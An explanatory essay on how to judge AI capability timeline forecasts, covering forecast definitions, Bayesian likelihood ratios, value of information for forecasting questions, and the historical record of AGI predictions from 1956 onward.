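# What Makes Forecasts of AI Capability Timelines Evidentially Informative

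## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will first have some stated capability, called the target capability. It may be a single date or a spread of probability over many dates. The target capability is usually broad, such as doing every job better and more cheaply than people can. AI this capable is commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these dates. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond.

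In a typical argument about AI timelines, one person says that AI will match human experts within a few years, another replies that people have always said so, and a third asks what AI will still be unable to do in two years. All three remarks seem to bear on the date, but which of the speakers, if any, has given evidence about it?

Real people make forecasts like the first speaker's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Patel argues for this at length, while the speaker in the example has only stated a belief. The second speaker has reported something about earlier forecasters, and the third has asked a question whose answer might matter. Nobody can yet tell whether either remark counts against the first claim,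 because the first speaker has not explained what would count as matching an expert.

### What a complete forecast contains

A checkable forecast has a defined target, a date or distribution of dates, and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Some prominent forecasts lack one of these. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions in October 2026 with the line "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich marked his ten predictions from the year before as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and he holds that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027", which states no conditions. If one company announces AGI in 2027 and most researchers disagree, he will have to choose a definition after the fact.

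The AI company Anthropic made a somewhat fuller prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise target and some predictions about the period before it would have been better. The post then tries to restate the claim so that events could prove it true or false.

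For a forecast with all its parts, take the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

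- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, with performance in 2025 as the yardstick.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The rule for deciding is a vote: AGI has arrived once more than half of the panel agree that it exists.

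Almost every phrase in this wording affects the date. "Commercially available" excludes a system that a laboratory keeps to itself. "Every" occupation means that a single occupation AI can't yet do is enough to delay the date. Because of the vote, the panelists are, strictly speaking, forecasting when their colleagues will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

Many forecasts also rest on a condition that readers easily miss. The dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The AI Futures Project, which published the update and regularly forecasts timelines, settled on this kind of assumption only recently. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they described the actual future or one in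 which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a treaty halted AI research in 2027 and AGI arrived in 2045, an unconditional forecast of 2030 would be wrong, but a forecast of 2030 that assumed no major deliberate slowdown would remain untested.

### What a median leaves out

News reports usually reduce a forecast to its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but the median means little without the rest of the forecast. The median is 2050 for the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel and 2047 for the superforecasters.

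To begin with, both medians assume that AGI arrives this century. The panelists first gave a probability that this would happen before 2100, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. The experts then gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again on the assumption that it comes before 2100. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the assumption:

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | With no such assumption |
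|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | about 80% |

This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions. It moves the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving from 2050 to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. It also leaves about a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within thirteen years, which is substantial for anyone who would need to prepare for it, and about a one-in-five chance that it does not arrive this century.

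The spread around a median can also be lopsided. In late October 2025, a question opened by the user Anthony (2020) on the forecasting platform Metaculus showed a median of June 2033 for the first "general AI system". The middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045, which is less than five years before the median and twelve years after it. Forecasts often have this shape because only a few years separate the present from an early median, whereas delays can last for decades.

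Individuals' medians can mislead in the same way. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Someone who heard only the median might think Erdil sees nothing dramatic coming soon.

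Such details often get lost when others report a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies to several news articles, including one in *The Guardian*, that the group thought contained substantial errors about its forecasts.

### Capability, deployment and effect on society

Two people can also give different dates because they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, separates three of them. Technical capability arrives when a system that can do the task in question first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that capability. The effect on society begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labor markets,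 national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

The gaps between these events vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Forecasters therefore can't turn a capability forecast into an economic one by adding a fixed number of years. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition falls between capability and deployment because it requires the system to be on sale at a tolerable price but doesn't require any firm to have bought it.

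Capability itself comes in several sizes, and here the AI Futures Project has been careful. It forecasts a series of milestones, nearer achievements on the way to the largest ones. In rising order, three of them are:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
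- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Confusing these milestones can weaken an argument. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier, chiefly because of that report. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about any later milestone. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to expert-level AI in every field, because they think progress in other fields depends on data that is slow to collect. The objection seems correct, since METR did not study that step, but a forecaster who already thinks the step is short has good reason to move the dates for both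 milestones earlier.

Metaculus has a simpler example. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is about a demanding kind of general AI, and another question on the platform is about a "weakly general" kind. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2033 for the first and August 2027 for the second. A journalist could have reported either date as the forecast for "AGI". The terms of such questions have to be concrete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the terms of the first Metaculus question, requires the AI to pass, among other things, a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio, against judges instructed to try to expose it.

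### Where the dates come from

Forecasters arrive at their dates in four main ways, and often combine them.

Expert surveys collect forecasts from AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues review a large 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They attribute the gap largely to how the survey framed the two questions. Researchers know the technology well, but nobody can yet have a record of predicting correctly when AGI will arrive.

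Tournaments and prediction platforms pool many people's judgments and reward accuracy with points or money. They have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. Questions about AGI need criteria that a referee can apply, which usually means a narrower and easier target. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the dates forecast on platforms earlier than those from surveys.

Trend extrapolation projects the past growth of a measured quantity into the future. One such quantity is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it has grown faster since. Extrapolating this trend only predicts when AI systems will reach a given time horizon, so forecasters must also decide which time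 horizon would amount to the target capability.

Explicit models express that decision and others like it as numbers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for milestones from the full automation of coding up to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version simple enough to work by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to twenty times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That points to the spring of 2028, and anyone who disputes the date can say which of the three numbers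 is wrong.

Judgment enters even here. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland lengthens the full model's dates to allow for mistakes in it that nobody has found yet.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The forecasts below all date from 2026. One comes from the researcher Paul Christiano. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his interview with Patel.

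| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nothing slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
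| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI on the platform's terms | Median about 2033 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | AGI on the institute's terms | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
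| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from differences in timing and in the questions asked, which have little to do with opinions about AI. The institute's panelists answered half a year before the November forecasters, who had seen METR's report, and dates can move a long way in that time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), written in April, gave Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. By November both thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder target, likely in 2027. The panel's question was also more demanding than most because it included a price limit and a vote. The table doesn't show whose forecasts deserve more trust, although Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost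 everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

Forecasters still disagree when they use the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, gave different probabilities for the same event by the same deadline. They agree that their disagreement is about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research with roughly the same computers and data, and the improved systems then do so again. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not carry AI past human experts within a few years. Erdil accepts that it could, but thinks the evidence so far is too weak to support that much confidence.

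## When an argument is evidence, and how strong it is

Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support Kokotajlo's confidence. Judging that claim requires a way to measure the strength of evidence, and probability theory has a standard one. An observation is evidence about the date of AGI if it is more probable under one hypothesis about the date than under another, and strong evidence if it is much more probable.

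### The likelihood ratio

To compare the hypotheses that AGI will and won't arrive within the next five years, we can estimate how probable an observation would be under each, then divide the first probability by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* also calls the Bayes factor. A ratio above 1 favors arrival within five years, and a ratio below 1 favors the alternative. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way.

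The odds form of Bayes' rule, as in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, turns this ratio into a new forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The table below starts from a 20% forecast that AGI will arrive within five years, and the other numbers in it are invented.

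| Observation | Chance of it if AGI is near | Chance of it if AGI is not near | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark people make either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| AI meets a milestone | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | about 47% |
| AI misses the milestone | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | about 9% |

If AI meets the milestone, the odds rise by a factor of 3.5, from 1:4 to 3.5:4, and the forecast rises from 20% to about 47% (3.5/7.5). Failure divides the odds by about 2.7, so success is slightly stronger evidence here. The remark leaves the forecast at 20%.

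Two of these numbers are easy to confuse. The 70% is the chance that AI meets the milestone if AGI is near, and the 47% is the chance that AGI is near if AI meets the milestone. Statisticians call the 70% the "likelihood" of the hypothesis, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

The starting forecast matters too. The same success would take someone who began at 5% to about 16% and someone who began at 60% to 84%, so all three people would still disagree after learning the same thing.

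Real disputes are mostly about the 70% and the 20%. *Inductive Logic* compares such figures to medical tests. A white cell count is evidence for or against a disease only if the doctor has some view of how the disease affects white cells. Likewise, an AI milestone is evidence only with a bridge premise, a claim that connects meeting or missing the milestone to the date of the target capability. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but rough limits can be enough. A forecaster who starts at 20% and is sure only that the ratio of the two probabilities lies between 2 and 5 should end up between 33% and 56%.

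### Expected changes average out to zero

Before the result is in, the forecaster can work out how likely each outcome is. There is a 20% chance that AGI is near, in which case AI meets the milestone with probability 70%, and an 80% chance that it isn't, in which case the probability is 20%. Together these make a 30% chance of success. The forecast therefore has a 30% chance of rising to 47% and a 70% chance of falling to 9%, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original 20%:

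0.30 × 46.7% + 0.70 × 8.6% = 20%

Whatever the numbers, a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might follow the evidence, weighted by their probabilities. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) derives this from the rules of probability in three lines. If a forecaster expected the evidence to raise the forecast on average, the forecast should already be higher.

So if success counts as evidence for early arrival, failure must count as evidence for late arrival. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In those trials, fear in prison counted as proof of guilt, and so did a lack of fear, because witches were thought to put on a bold front.

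Arguments about AI can have a milder form of the same problem. Mowshowitz (2017), in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, describes views on which an impressive new result mostly shows that one particular problem was easier than people thought, and so barely changes the expected date of AGI. A reader's comment on the post points out that someone who holds such a view can't consistently move that date much later each time AI falls short of a prediction.

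The two possible changes can differ in size. A forecaster who is almost sure that AI will miss a milestone learns little if it does, but has to make a large change if AI succeeds. A forecaster can therefore make many small changes in one direction without breaking the rule, provided there was a real chance of a large change in the other.

*What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the caveat that forecasts do tend to drift toward the truth once we condition on it. In the example, the average forecast after the milestone is about 35% if AGI really is near and about 16% if it isn't. If AGI came early, someone looking back would see that forecasts had mostly moved in one direction. That pattern alone doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly, because they didn't know at the time whether AGI was near.

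The rule also applies only to a fixed claim, such as "AGI arrives before December 2031". The claim "AGI arrives within five years" changes every day because its deadline moves, and its probability stays the same in a model with a constant yearly chance of arrival.

### Would the speaker have said it anyway?

The likelihood ratio suggests a simple test for spoken arguments. If the speaker would have said the same thing whether the capability was two years away or fifty, the remark is no evidence about which is true.

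Kokotajlo's estimate that AI had doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies is fairly strong evidence that AI will automate their work soon, since he would have been much less likely to report it if that were fifty years away. A prediction that AGI is a few years off is weak evidence when it comes from someone who has made it every year since 1990, because they would probably have made it again whether or not AGI was near.

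In 2017 Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning against AI researchers who were confident that AGI was decades away. He thought they were confident mostly because they didn't see how to build it with the tools they had. But that describes the researchers' knowledge, and researchers can fail to see how to build something fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one in 1942.

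Yudkowsky added that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, so a typical researcher, who knows less, can't tell from personal experience how close the leading project is. He also argued that engineers at the frontier always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do things that are only just possible. They would probably say in any year that current systems take enormous effort to get working.

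The likelihood ratio of such remarks may not be 1, though. The cases of Wright and Fermi show that well-informed people sometimes call a technology distant when it's close. The ratio also depends on how often people say this when the technology really is distant, and we can't learn that from two famous cases that are remembered because they are surprising. Researchers are probably more likely to see a way forward shortly before a breakthrough than decades before it. Fermi, for example, had stopped doubting by the last few months.

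A familiar remark can still be weak evidence. Suppose that 95% of researchers would say "I don't see how to do it" if AGI were more than five years away, and 80% would say it if AGI were within five years. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so hearing the remark from one researcher lowers a 20% forecast of AGI within five years to about 17%. A researcher is four times as likely to see how to do it if AGI is that near, so hearing from one who does raises the 20% forecast to 50%.

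Repetition can make up for the weakness only to the extent that people reached the view independently. If ten researchers did so, multiplying the ratios would bring the forecast down to about 4%. But researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. If nine of them are only passing on the opinion of the tenth, the forecast should stay near 17%. It also shouldn't change each time one person repeats a view every year without checking it against anything new.

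Incentives further weaken these remarks as evidence. Mowshowitz observes that a researcher who says AGI is near looks foolish if it doesn't come and gets little credit if it does. "Decades" is therefore the safe answer whatever the researcher privately thinks, so it is weak evidence about the date. Enthusiasts have incentives too, and Yudkowsky noted that excited predictions of flight had probably sounded much the same for decades.

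Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against anyone who is *confident* that AGI is distant only because they can't see how to build it. It doesn't show that AGI is near. To give stronger evidence for a long wait, a researcher has to say what is missing and why it will take decades to supply, since those claims could turn out to be false if AGI is near.

### Doubts about the speaker

Some remarks about forecasts are evidence about the forecaster rather than the date. Yudkowsky also asked a panel of prominent AI researchers what AI would still be unable to do in two years, and took their near-silence as a sign that they had no model of AI progress. Mowshowitz disagrees, because someone with an excellent model would also need time to work out an answer and would risk public embarrassment by giving one. If people with and without models would both hesitate, hesitation is weak evidence of whether someone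 has a model. Even if the panelists had no model, that would have been a reason to ignore their dates, not to expect AGI sooner.

Some invented numbers show why. Imagine a forecaster who announces that AGI will arrive within five years, and two possibilities about this person:

- A reliable forecaster would make the announcement with probability 80% if it were true and 10% if it were false.
- An unreliable one would make it with probability 60% in either case.

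A listener who starts at 20% and thinks the two possibilities equally likely should move to 33% on hearing the announcement. A listener who then learns that the forecaster is unreliable should return to 20% but go no lower, because an unreliable forecaster's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability should fall below 20% only if the forecaster makes the announcement more often when it is false than when it is true.

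Discrediting a forecaster only removes whatever weight the forecast had. The listener still needs other evidence to decide between early and late timelines.

### Reasons to act

Evidence about when AGI will arrive is also different from a reason to act. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay was mainly about this difference. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false, but people still leave the building when they hear one because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no such signal for AGI, and thought people who waited for one before working on AI safety would wait too long. A reader can accept his advice not to wait without changing their forecast.

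Decision theorists have a precise measure of what evidence is worth to someone making a choice. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines the value of a free experiment as the expected result of choosing after seeing its outcome, minus the expected result of choosing now.

Suppose a government can prepare for AGI at a cost of 10, and that being unprepared when AGI arrives would cost it 100. At a 20% forecast, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, so the government should prepare. Now suppose it can wait, at no cost, to see whether AI meets the milestone from the table. If AI meets it, the government should still prepare. If AI misses it, the forecast drops to 8.6% and doing nothing has an expected cost of 8.6, so the government should not prepare. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected cost falls from 10 to 9, so waiting to see the result is worth 1.

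If preparing cost only 5, the government should prepare whether or not the milestone was reached. Learning the result would then have no value for this decision, although it would be just as informative about the date. People who refuse to prepare until the timeline is clearer should be able to name a result that would change what they do.

### The value of information

Forecasters also need to decide which questions are worth following. They can compare questions by their value of information, which is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to one question to reduce uncertainty about another. This number accounts for both how likely an event is and how much it would change the forecast, so an event that would change the forecast enormously may add little if it almost certainly won't happen.

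The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For a yes-or-no question to which someone gives probability p, the formula is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and zero at 0% or 100%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, call the question that finally matters U, for "ultimate question", and a nearer event that might bear on it C, for "crux". The value of information is then the entropy now minus the entropy that the forecaster expects to be left with:

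value of information = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U if C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))

Here are two cruxes for a forecaster who puts U at 40%:

| Crux | Chance that it happens | P(U) if it does | P(U) if it doesn't | Value of information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even bet | 50% | 60% | 20% | about 0.12 bits | 13% |
| A dramatic surprise | 2% | 95% | about 39% | about 0.02 bits | 2% |

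At 40% the entropy is 0.97 bits. In the first case, it stays at 0.97 if the event happens and falls to 0.72 if it doesn't. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected entropy is 0.85 bits, a gain of about 0.12 bits. In the second case, the event would nearly settle the question, but it has only a 2% chance of happening, and its absence moves the forecast by only about one percentage point. The expected information gain is therefore roughly six times as large in the first case.

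The last column divides the value of information by the entropy the forecaster started with, which is the most that any crux could remove. This corrects for differences in how much forecasters can expect to learn, so we can compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who gives U a one-in-a-million chance can't expect to learn much, because by the averaging rule they have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises the figure to 0.1%.

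Uncertainty only has to fall *on average*. In the earlier example, meeting the milestone raises the forecast from 20% to 47%, which is almost a coin toss, so entropy rises from 0.72 to nearly 1 bit. The milestone still provides about 0.13 bits of information on average, or 18% of the maximum, because missing it is more likely than meeting it and makes the forecaster much surer that AGI isn't near.

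In practice, people's answers are often inconsistent. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post about getting experts to spell out their reasoning, gives the example of an expert who first puts U at 10%, then considers a related event and gives answers that imply U is 13% likely. The post keeps such mismatches and treats them as information, on the grounds that a crux that changes someone's mind must be informative. Scoring questions this way is risky. If the expert puts U at 13% whether or not the event happens, the event is irrelevant and the expert has just reconsidered U, but the post's formula still gives the event a small positive value. McCaslin and colleagues instead asked people to revise answers that contradicted each other.

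### When two people disagree

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer together, so McCaslin and colleagues have a second measure, the value of discrimination. They score the present disagreement by how much each person would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Then they calculate the disagreement that would remain if the crux happened and if it didn't, and average the two, weighted by a compromise between the pair's estimates of how likely the crux is. They subtract this average from the present disagreement. A positive value means the pair can expect to disagree less once they know the answer. If the value equals the present disagreement, the answer will resolve it completely.

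Suppose Anne and Bob agree that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if AI meets a certain milestone next year and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Anne thinks AI has an 80% chance of meeting the milestone and Bob thinks 20%, so Anne's overall forecast is 58% and Bob's is 22%. In a year they will agree completely, so the question of whether AI will meet the milestone has the highest possible value of discrimination.

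Carl is at 60% and Dana is at 20%, and both think AI has an even chance of meeting another milestone. Carl would go to 80% if AI met it and 40% if it didn't, while Dana would go to 35% or 5%. Both would learn a good deal, but their expected disagreement on this measure rises by about a quarter, so they could watch AI progress together for a year and end up further apart.

Anne and Bob can also each expect to persuade the other. Anne thinks success is likely, so she expects Bob's forecast to rise, on average, from 22% to her own forecast of 58%. Bob expects Anne's to fall, on average, to 22%. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves a general version of this: under certain conditions, the more informative the evidence is, the closer people expect it to bring someone else's estimate to their own. The averaging rule still holds, because it applies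 only to the change people expect in their own forecasts. Both sides can therefore sincerely believe that the evidence will persuade the other, and this belief isn't evidence for either forecast.

### Finding informative questions about AI

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk. They used these events to write 75 forecasting questions and to build conditional trees, which are diagrams in which each branch shows how an event would change the probability of extinction.

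Eight superforecasters then screened every question, giving each about a minute's thought. Next, the researchers ran longer surveys, with about 20 minutes per question, and compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

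Even the good questions had low scores. The best was about AI unintentionally killing more than a million people, followed by an ineffective global response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, and most of the others scored below 2%.

With so few raters, one person can also change the average a lot. The top question for 2030 was about AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. Its average score was 3.55%, and nearly nine-tenths of that came from one superforecaster's score of 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the interview questions for 2030 would have been about six times as informative as the popular ones without that answer.

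The comparison also favored the interview questions somewhat. The superforecasters who rated them had helped select them in the screening round, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. People on those platforms also mostly write questions that matter in themselves rather than as signs of something else. The result still suggests that the AI questions with the most forecasters are often not the ones that would teach people the most.

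The value of information measures what people expect to learn, and they may be wrong about that. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts, or accurate forecasts over several decades. Many of their participants at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability. The superforecasters' average starting estimate of the extinction risk also changed. It was 0.25% in July 2023, but 0.94% when seven of them answered a follow-up survey in early 2024, because two had roughly quadrupled their figures. The researchers suggest asking participants for new forecasts once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

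The study was about extinction, so its rankings don't carry over to arrival dates. One popular question was whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The superforecasters gave this about an even chance but rated the question at only 0.14% of the maximum, because the answer would hardly have changed their estimates of the extinction risk. Four experts who were more worried about AI rated it at 4.19%. The same question would score extremely high for a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but only because the two questions are nearly the same. *The promise of conditional forecasting* rules out cruxes that overlap with the ultimate question in this way, so anyone who repeated the study for AI timelines would have to leave that one out and look for earlier signs.

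## What past forecasting failures show

People usually respond to early forecasts of AGI by pointing out that similar forecasts have failed before. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in 1957 that machines could already think, and that the range of problems they could handle would match the human mind's "in a visible future". In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that AGI would arrive in 1978. Both men knew the field well, and both were wrong by decades. Today's forecasters are answering the same question and have never seen AGI arrive either, so they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and on this argument we should discount their forecasts.

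People draw three different conclusions from this record, and each needs its own premise:

- Forecasts of AGI carry little information. This follows if past forecasters would have given much the same dates whether AGI was near or not, and today's forecasters are like them in that respect.
- Forecasts of AGI are too early. This requires a fair sample of forecasts in which the errors lean one way, and a cause of the lean that is still at work.
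- AGI is far off. This requires evidence about the technology, such as an obstacle that nobody knows how to get past.

Someone who hears a forecast of 2030 should ignore it if such forecasts carry no information, and treat it as a forecast of 2050 if they are about 20 years too early. If that person's own estimate rests on other evidence, only an argument about the technology would give them a reason to expect a longer wait.

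### What people predicted between 1956 and 2012

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traced many famous AI forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate how optimistic forecasters were.

Some forecasts were as bold as their reputation suggests. In his 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics would admire. It took forty years for a computer to beat the chess champion. Good kept revising his date, and by 1970 he expected AGI around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than he had forecast eight years before. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence'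 will be substantially solved".

Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is harder to interpret. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he predicted that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, including some manual work and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI. But the context defends Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one, because he still predicted that machines would be able to do all the work, even if it made economic sense to leave some of it to people.

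A quotation attributed to Minsky in *Life* magazine deserves less trust. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported him as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got facts wrong. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

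The famous optimists weren't typical of their field. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. Of them, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected to wait until at least 1992, and the largest group until after 2022. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares this survey with ten from 2005 onward. Only two of the ten had a median forecast further from the survey year than the 1972 survey did. The comparison is rough because the 1972 survey seems to have offered no answers between 20 and 50 years.

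Experts largely stopped predicting AGI for about two decades, so it is inaccurate to say that people have always predicted it. After about 1973, few experts discussed AGI as a medium-term possibility, and the best-known collection of forecasts includes only three from between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task, such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another that expectations had again risen too high.

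### A study of 95 predictions

That collection began as a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each timeline to a single date and looked for patterns.

The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years or more, but they clustered 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. That range included 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times covered a similar range. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were no different from anyone else's, and that new predictions probably had the same flaws as the failed ones. They also rejected the popular theory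 that people predict AGI just in time to save their own lives, after finding that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The result about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person made their prediction. Its entry "expert authority" covered both experts who gave only their intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

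Armstrong supplied new figures, with the predictors sorted by what they did:

| Group | Predicted AGI in 10–25 years | Predicted AGI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
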